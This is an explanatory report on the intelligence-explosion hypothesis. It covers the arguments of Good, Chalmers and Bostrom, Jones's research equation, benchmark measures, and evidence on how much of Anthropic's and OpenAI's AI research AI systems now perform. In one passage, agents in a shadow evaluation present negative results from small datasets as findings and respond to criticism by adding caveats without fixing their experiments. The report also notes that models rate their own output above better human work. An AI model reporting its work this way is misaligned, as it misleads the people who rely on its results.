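# Intelligence Explosion and Sudden AI Breakthroughs as Sources of Unpredictable Systemic Risk

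## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the terms needed to follow it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do so much of the work of AI research that years of ordinary progress take months or less. The idea is based on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more. This loop does not have to run fast. AI systems already write most of the code for engineers at the leading AI companies, and AI progress over the last few years has been rapid but fairly steady.

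People who build AI systems debate whether the loop could speed up drastically. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judged that preliminary evidence suggests it could, and urged governments to prepare. (R&D is research and development.) The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A leap in AI ability could also come from a single discovery, without the loop. Either event could happen too fast for laws, safety tests and institutions to keep up, but the arguments for each are different.

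### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the case for an explosion in a paper that some later authors date to 1965 and others to 1966. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had in mind a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, and held that human survival depended on building one early. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

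1. Machines can come to exceed people at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. A better designer builds a still better designer, and the step can repeat.
4. The gains do not shrink too fast from one step to the next.

If all of these hold, machine intelligence will rise far above human intelligence. Good stated the points about intellectual work and design, then wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the passage only implies the repetition. Good also didn't say how large the gains would be, and the conclusion depends on their size. Someone who walks half the distance to a wall, then half of what is left, and so on, moves forward at every step but never gets past the wall. Similarly, each machine in a line could be better than its maker, yet the whole line could stay only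 a little above where it began.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's sentence and says the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop has to wait for an input that runs short.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). At the time, people discussed the argument mostly in popular books and on internet forums, and academic philosophers had largely ignored it. Chalmers's version has three steps. First, people build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. AI more intelligent than any human then follows soon after. Finally comes superintelligence, which is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument assumes that nothing prevents these steps, such as a disaster,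 a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to stop them.

One of Chalmers's arguments for human-level AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to match it. The next step, to AI that surpasses human level, is supported by the experience that almost every program written so far could soon be improved. The further step to superintelligence needs a stronger assumption, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis.

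Chalmers considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument and listed several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain allows only a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Or more intelligent systems might be no better at designing other systems. None of the 27 authors who commented on the paper for a journal issue concentrated on this assumption, which mildly disappointed Chalmers.

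A small calculation shows how much depends on how the gain changes from one generation to the next. It starts with a machine whose ability is 100 and a first successor that is 10% better. After that, the gain per generation either shrinks by a tenth each time, stays the same, or grows by a tenth each time.

| Gain per generation | Ability after 3 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
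| Shrinks: 10%, 9%, 8.1% ... | 130 | 188 | 235 |
| Constant: 10%, 10%, 10% ... | 133 | 259 | 673 |
| Grows: 10%, 11%, 12.1% ... | 137 | 436 | about 13,400 |

After three generations, the lines are hard to tell apart. By the twentieth, the line with growing gains is more than fifty times as high as the line with shrinking gains, which will never pass 265. With Chalmers's steeper decline, where the gain halves each time, the ceiling is only about 21% above the starting point. Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling, though. If the first gain is 10% and later gains are a half, a third, a quarter and so on of that 10%, ability grows without limit but takes roughly 620 generations to double, which is too slow to be an explosion in practice.

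Chalmers also weakened the thesis to make it easier to defend. A hundred sufficiently large steps within one family of designs would be enough, so the thesis need not hold for every possible system or forever. The argument also doesn't require a single quantity called "intelligence". It works with any ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming skill, provided that the abilities people care about rise with it. This condition matters in the "narrow" acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues model, where AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but the broader abilities that drive the economy do not keep up.

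A harder problem is how to measure intelligence. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. So the argument is interesting only for measures that match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence.

The argument also provides only a loose timetable. Chalmers allowed centuries for the arrival of human-level AI and decades for each later step, which is much slower than years of progress in months. The case for speed draws on a separate argument, set out by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, that machines that design computers will work faster as computers get faster. Chalmers called this a "speed explosion" and pointed out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could in principle each happen without the other.

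### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) deals with speed directly, in a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom gave no units for any of these quantities, so the formula cannot yield a forecast, but it does show which factors to examine.

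Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked through the algebra. Write I for intelligence and let the effort be αI + β, where αI comes from the system and β from outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in a straight line with intelligence, the ratio settles towards a constant, and intelligence goes up by about the same amount every year. To see this in numbers, leave out the outside researchers and suppose that a system at 100 gains 10 points a year. At 200 it puts in twice the effort. With constant recalcitrance it now gains 20 points a year, but if improvement has also become twice as hard, it still gains 10. Bostrom, according to Benthall, did not consider the case in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence.

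Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall, or at least stay low, around the human level. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group commentary on the relevant chapter, lists the reasons. A last key insight might turn up when everything else is ready, a system able to read might quickly absorb the whole internet, and its owners might simply buy more hardware. Readers objected at the time that developers would surely have used up such easy gains on the way to human-level AI. Events have since supported the objection, as developers trained their models on much of the internet and spent enormous sums on chips while people still ran the research. The commentary's reconstruction of the argument also assumes that, once a system drives most of its own improvement, recalcitrance will not grow much on the way to superintelligence. Good made the same assumption, and stating it in a formula does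 not add support for it.

Bostrom's idea of a crossover, the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work, has held up better. The commentary illustrates it with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company then saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to notice. If Google's products did most of its employees' work, a 10% improvement would speed up the next one by close to 10%. The strength of the loop therefore depends on how much of the employees' work is done with the products they are improving.

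Benthall went on to argue that an explosion is unlikely because intelligence requires prediction, and a system cannot improve its predictions indefinitely by rewriting itself. No calculation can be more accurate than a perfect one, hardware limits speed, and better data has to come from the outside world. These limits are real, but they make an explosion unlikely only if they are near, and Benthall's argument contains no estimate of how near they are. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human thinking is even close to what physics permits. Benthall did not consider the argument from prediction decisive, and it applies least to AI systems that also gain access to more data and faster machines.

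### Assistance, automation, acceleration and explosion

People use "recursive self-improvement" for situations with very different consequences. Ord uses it for any case where AI helps with AI research, including cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Others use it more narrowly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, require that a system improve its capacity to improve, and find that no deployed system has convincingly done so. They note that most attempts to have a language model improve itself without outside help level off quickly. These attempts involve systems that revise their own answers, prompts or code, often with no external check on the result, so they are weaker evidence about a company whose AI systems run experiments and build a successor from scratch. The broad sense is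 more useful because it leaves open how strong the feedback loop is and how fast it runs.

Full automation of AI research is a further step. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point where AI can, by itself, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might keep employing people after that point because new methods spread slowly or a regulator requires it.

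Automating research does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. A laboratory that hands all its research to AI systems might immediately move twice as fast, but if each further discovery is much harder than the last, it will slow down again, and it will have no human researchers left to replace for another boost. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when human labour and computing power stay fixed. The definition holds these inputs fixed because AI companies have been hiring and buying chips rapidly, and more spending can speed up progress for a while. Only with the inputs fixed is it clear whether AI's contribution to AI research is causing the acceleration. Even then, the acceleration may be temporary. AI might speed up the parts of research where results are easy to check, and progress would stall once the other parts became the bottleneck, the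 part that limits the whole process.

An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, and authors who otherwise agree define it differently. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. A tenfold speed-up that lasted three years and then faded would meet only the first definition, since a year's progress would take about five weeks but capabilities would stay finite. A curve that reached infinity on paper in the year 2300 would meet the second, even if progress seemed ordinary to everyone alive today.

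Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Researchers treat it as a sign that a model must stop matching reality before the date when it reaches infinity. The looser definition is more useful for questions of risk, because a tenfold acceleration would affect society however growth continued afterwards. The two definitions are still linked, since Chan and colleagues count self-sustaining acceleration as a necessary condition for an explosion driven by software alone.

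A third, still broader use of the phrase covers science and technology as a whole. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the researchers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers could compress decades of development into years or months. But AI progress could speed up without medicine or physics keeping pace, because many experiments in those fields are slow and expensive.

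### Discontinuities and systemic risk

AI progress can accelerate without being sudden. If a measure of AI ability has been rising by 10 points a year and then rises by 12, 15, 19 and 24 points in successive years, progress is accelerating, but each year plausibly continues from the last and an attentive observer can follow the change. If it instead rises by 10, 10 and then 60 points, the last increase is a discontinuity, meaning a jump well above the earlier trend. One new method could cause such a jump without any self-improvement, and self-improvement could produce smooth acceleration throughout.

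In practice the patterns can look alike, because the public sees AI progress through new models released months apart. If progress inside a company accelerates smoothly while releases continue at the same pace, outsiders see larger and larger steps. Ord considers this a danger because bigger jumps between models remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. "Discontinuity" also has a second sense in philosophy. *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses it for a break in human history caused by accelerated growth, and that growth could be smooth.

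A risk is systemic when a failure can spread through connected institutions, markets or infrastructure. European Union law gives "systemic risk" a narrower meaning. A bank's collapse is a systemic failure if it stops payments at a hundred other firms, but not if only the bank's shareholders lose money. Rapid AI progress could cause systemic failures because courts, regulators, hospitals and armies all need time to respond, and an acceleration would leave them all with less time at once.

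MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the nuclear standoff of 1962, would have lasted 31 hours. The faster pace would have mattered only because human thought and institutional timetables would not have sped up too. Chan and colleagues give a biological example of the same imbalance. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture, deliver and administer each vaccine dose, while a virus spreads by itself.

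Such a risk can still be predictable in aggregate. Nobody knows which houses will burn next year, but the total number of fires changes little from year to year, so an insurer can use past totals to set premiums. No intelligence explosion has occurred, so there is no comparable record to use. The table of machine generations suggests a further difficulty, which is that lines that end up at 235 and 13,400 differ by about 5% after three generations, too little for existing measures of AI ability to detect reliably.

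### How developers train AI and how researchers measure it

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers. In the main phase of training, developers run vast amounts of text and other data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. In a second phase, called post-training, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or coding, and the training process reinforces the attempts that succeed. Running the finished model to do work is called inference. Training and inference both take place on specialised chips, whose computing power is known as "compute".

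A model can improve because its developer used more compute, better data or better methods. Researchers measure progress in methods by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new technique halves the compute required, algorithmic efficiency doubles. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the compute behind notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that algorithmic efficiency was rising about threefold a year. Most recent work on intelligence explosions concentrates on software, meaning methods, code and data, because a company can use a better method almost immediately, while more or better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

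Researchers need a scale to tell whether AI progress is speeding up, and they mostly use two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, into one score. A single benchmark measures progress poorly over long periods because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together. An examiner could compare pupils who sat different papers in a similar way, as long as the papers overlapped. The method uses item-response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, the index covers coding,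 mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. The scale is fixed so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

A point on this scale has no meaning outside it. Ability as estimated by the Rosetta Stone method has risen in a straight line over time, but this does not rule out accelerating AI progress. Chalmers's worry about rescaled measures applies here. If every ten points stood for a doubling of some underlying ability, a straight line on the index would mean exponential growth in that ability. A bend in the line is therefore easier to interpret than its overall shape. A single score also hides uneven strengths, and Chan and colleagues caution that success on benchmarks may not produce real productivity gains.

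The other measure, the time horizon, has a more natural unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks for which it knows or estimates this time. Longer tasks are generally harder for the models. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which a model succeeds a stated share of the time, usually half. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a person four hours. This does not mean that the model works for four hours, or that anyone could trust it with a four-hour job, since it fails the other half.

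The measure is weakest at the top of its range, where a speed-up would appear first. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of these take a person eight hours or more. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, too few remain to measure how much further its ability extends. Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which stronger models have since overtaken.

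Analytical choices also affect the estimates more as fewer tasks remain that are hard enough to test the models. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. Such an error can distort the recent part of a trend line even if the models haven't changed. METR also measures some public models only long after release and others never, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

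## How much of AI research is already done by AI

AI research has several steps, and AI systems are much better at some of them than at others. Suppose a team suspects that removing repeated passages from its training data would produce a better model. Someone has to choose this question over others, design an experiment to test it, write the code and run it. Someone then has to work out whether a small improvement is real or luck, and decide whether to use the cleaned data in the next large training run. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, runs many of the experiments and often helps design them. People still make most of the other decisions.

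### Anthropic's estimate for the whole process

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an index meant to measure how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Chan and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from 1% five months earlier.

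Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the six-level scale from Epoch AI that the index uses. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. One level down, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work is at these two levels. None of it is at the top level, where AI would find a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involved.

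To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having Claude grade its own work. Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method, which makes comparisons between them difficult.

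The jump from 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more abrupt than it was. A task counts only once AI moves from "collaborates" to "leads", so a moderate improvement on many similar tasks can add a large share of the work at once. The 26% also doesn't measure the gain in speed. If that share took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up the work on which it only collaborates.

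### Writing code and running experiments

The figures for code are the most impressive and the easiest to misread. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, reports that as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for OpenAI in April, though his figure counted code that AI and people wrote together.

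In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. They also report that Claude's success rate in coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, as graded by a Claude model, reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

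OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models that write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The growth shows how quickly OpenAI's researchers took up these tools, but a company can use far more compute for AI coding without getting proportionately more research out of it.

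AI now clearly outperforms people at repeatedly running and adjusting an experiment, provided that the goal is fixed. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Favaro and Clark point out that the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold gain should not be expected in real training. The results are more useful for comparing models with each other and with people than for the size of the speedup itself.

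### Designing experiments

An engineer who can run a hundred experiments in a week still has to pick good ones, a skill researchers call "research taste". It is harder to test than coding because a model that writes better code will also get better results from mediocre ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two skills by having the model under test act only as a "Researcher", which describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second AI system, the "Coder", writes and runs all the code. The Coder is the same in every run and is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

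The benchmark has eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resistant to hostile prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end Nvidia chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt set the standard for it.

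Jaffe and Sherburn then measured how much computing the experts and the models needed to reach the same score. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 each, about a thirtieth of the experts' $9,123. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

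Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner than their predecessors did, but the quality of their final results has improved more slowly. Relative to the experts' results, it has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

The models also did not invent anything. An AI grader sorted 540 of their submissions by novelty and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 more experiments from the best runs contained none either. The human experts' submissions also contained no inventions, so the result does not show that models lack a creative ability that researchers have. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% followed a standard recipe, and 8% altered a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, in which case the test cannot show whether models could.

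The tasks are also tidier than most research, because scoring is quick and reliable and the Researcher can see its score on a practice set after each experiment. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid this score and how it was calculated. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and 0.54 is not a fair comparison with people because the experts could see the score. Still, a drop is what one would expect if the models rely on the score to guide them.

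### Judging results and choosing questions

In the strongest human attempts on TasteVal, people first measured how much results varied by chance from run to run, then disregarded any gain smaller than that when interpreting their experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. In the cleaned training data example, a researcher who skips this check might adopt a change that does nothing and then build the next ten experiments on it.

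Anthropic tested a related skill, choosing the next step in a research project, on its own researchers' sessions with Claude. Favaro and Clark describe 129 moments at which a researcher took a wrong turn. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the rest of the session, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5's proposals beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. The test is good evidence that models are improving at such decisions, but it does little to show that they now make them better than researchers do.

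AI systems did badly in the fullest test of open-ended research so far, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call a "shadow evaluation" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the use of AI models, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web, but could not look up the answers because the papers were not public. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission.

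The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed directions close to those of the original papers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results, and presented these as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for AI models. They asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times. No review recommended acceptance, and many raised the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, when they should have changed the experiments.

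The sample was very small, only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues accepted these weaknesses because blind review has worse ones. A developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances, and when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Repeating one evaluation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, produced nearly all the same failures, so they were not specific to one model or its tools.

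Stronger models have come out since, and Epoch AI tested six recent ones on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They did better on other tasks, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch studies trends in AI and does not build frontier models, so its tasks are only a partial guide to work inside an AI company.

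Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The 76% success rate for Claude's coding sessions may therefore be too high, since a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded.

None of these tests measures how well a model chooses a research question. The agents in the shadow evaluations and the models in TasteVal received their questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) comes closest. It tests whether a model can identify which proposal experienced researchers prefer in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. But experts can be wrong about which project will succeed, so agreement with them is only a rough measure of good judgment.

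### Deciding what to train

There is very little public evidence on the last step, deciding what goes into the next model. Companies cannot repeat a large training run hundreds of times to see whether a person or an AI system would have planned it better. Kirgis and colleagues mention one case that OpenAI advertised in July 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. They add that OpenAI's 81-page safety document for the models, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), does not mention this. In it, OpenAI judged that neither model had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

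Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

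### Why AI excels at some research and fails at other research

A model can beat experts at designing experiments while similar models cannot produce an acceptable paper, mainly because only the first task has a score. With a score, a system can try something, see at once whether it helped, and discard bad ideas quickly. In open-ended research, the researcher first has to decide what would count as an answer. If an experiment fails, the idea may be wrong or the dataset may be too small, and there is no score to show which. The agents in the shadow evaluations did get criticism, but a critical review shows only that something is wrong, not which different experiment would fix it.

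AI systems can make substantial progress on a research problem when the results can be scored, as an Anthropic project shows. Favaro and Clark report that Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

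Training may widen the difference, because developers can most easily reward a model for success when a computer can check it. How much this matters for an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI research a computer can score. Favaro and Clark argue that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The shadow evaluations count against part of this argument, since the agents failed at ordinary conference papers, which are far from breakthroughs. But a company trying to improve a model can usually measure more than a researcher writing a conference paper can. It can benefit greatly from systems that are good at optimisation but poor at research papers, as long as its staff keep choosing sensible things to optimise.

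### How much faster the work goes

Most figures for uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's output, are self-reported. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic also gave this figure in the model's system card. Favaro and Clark expect the true uplift was somewhat lower. A METR survey in May 2026 produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that by October, the average answer in informal Slack polls and interviews at Anthropic was about 12 times. METR treated this as very weak evidence.

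People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because models have improved. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. But better models do not make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI, so self-reported speedups remain unreliable.

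Self-reports can also be too high even when everyone answers honestly. Someone who spends 40% of the week coding, and now codes ten times as fast, may think AI has made them ten times as productive. But the rest of their work takes as long as before, so the same week's work takes 64% of the time, which makes them about 1.6 times as productive. Some of the extra output also has little value. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, 27% of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as convenient but inessential tools. The March poll tried to exclude such work by asking only about projects people would have worked on anyway. METR (2026) has criticised another Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Cunningham and colleagues use reported uplift to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop, so errors in self-reports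 affect that estimate too.

Making everyone at a company work four times as fast speeds up its progress by less than that, because experiments still need chips and time. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and guesses that speeding up everyone's work about fivefold would be enough.

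To measure the pace of progress directly, METR later spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, far less than the 12 times that employees reported for themselves.

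Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, where AI helps AI research most, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

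Anthropic's estimates rose over the same months. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic later put the speed-up at 1.7 times in its document on the Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the difference is not evidence that research sped up further between the two estimates.

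Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. McCandlish accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to verify. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly by how much.

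## How strong the feedback loop must be to sustain itself

AI already speeds up AI research, but progress will keep accelerating by itself only if this effect is strong enough. Each improvement must enable enough extra research to produce another that is proportionally at least as large. An economic model much older than today's AI systems shows how strong the feedback needs to be.

### Jones's equation

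In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research improves technology. For AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and δ is the productivity of a single researcher. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on that measure.

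The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice some of them will try the same idea, and all of them will spend more time coordinating, so λ is probably below 1. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

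growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 30% every time A doubles. With any β above zero, a fixed group of researchers makes slower and slower proportional progress. As Ord explains, Jones thought technology had nevertheless kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

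### What changes when AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI systems can do all of the research as well as people can. The amount of labour then depends on how many copies a company can run. If its chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, they can run 20,000 once efficiency doubles. Labour therefore equals compute times efficiency, L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

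growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, the growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. That is, the extra AI researchers must add more to progress, after allowing for duplicated work, than is lost as ideas get harder to find.

The following examples start from the same point, with efficiency taking 12 months to double for the first time.

| λ | β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
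|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.7 months | 1.8 months | 4.7 years |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 14.8 months | 6.5 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. In the first row, the equation reaches infinity about eight months later, an example of singular growth. Ord shows that this infinity depends on the equation's particular form, so the row is better read as a prediction of rapid acceleration for as long as the equation holds.

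The table leaves out the immediate jump in speed that full automation would probably bring, so a company could start out eight times as fast and still be in the third row. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this jump separately from the feedback loop.

In this model, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. However, the model assumes that research needs only labour, so a shortage of compute for experiments could stop progress that the equation allows.

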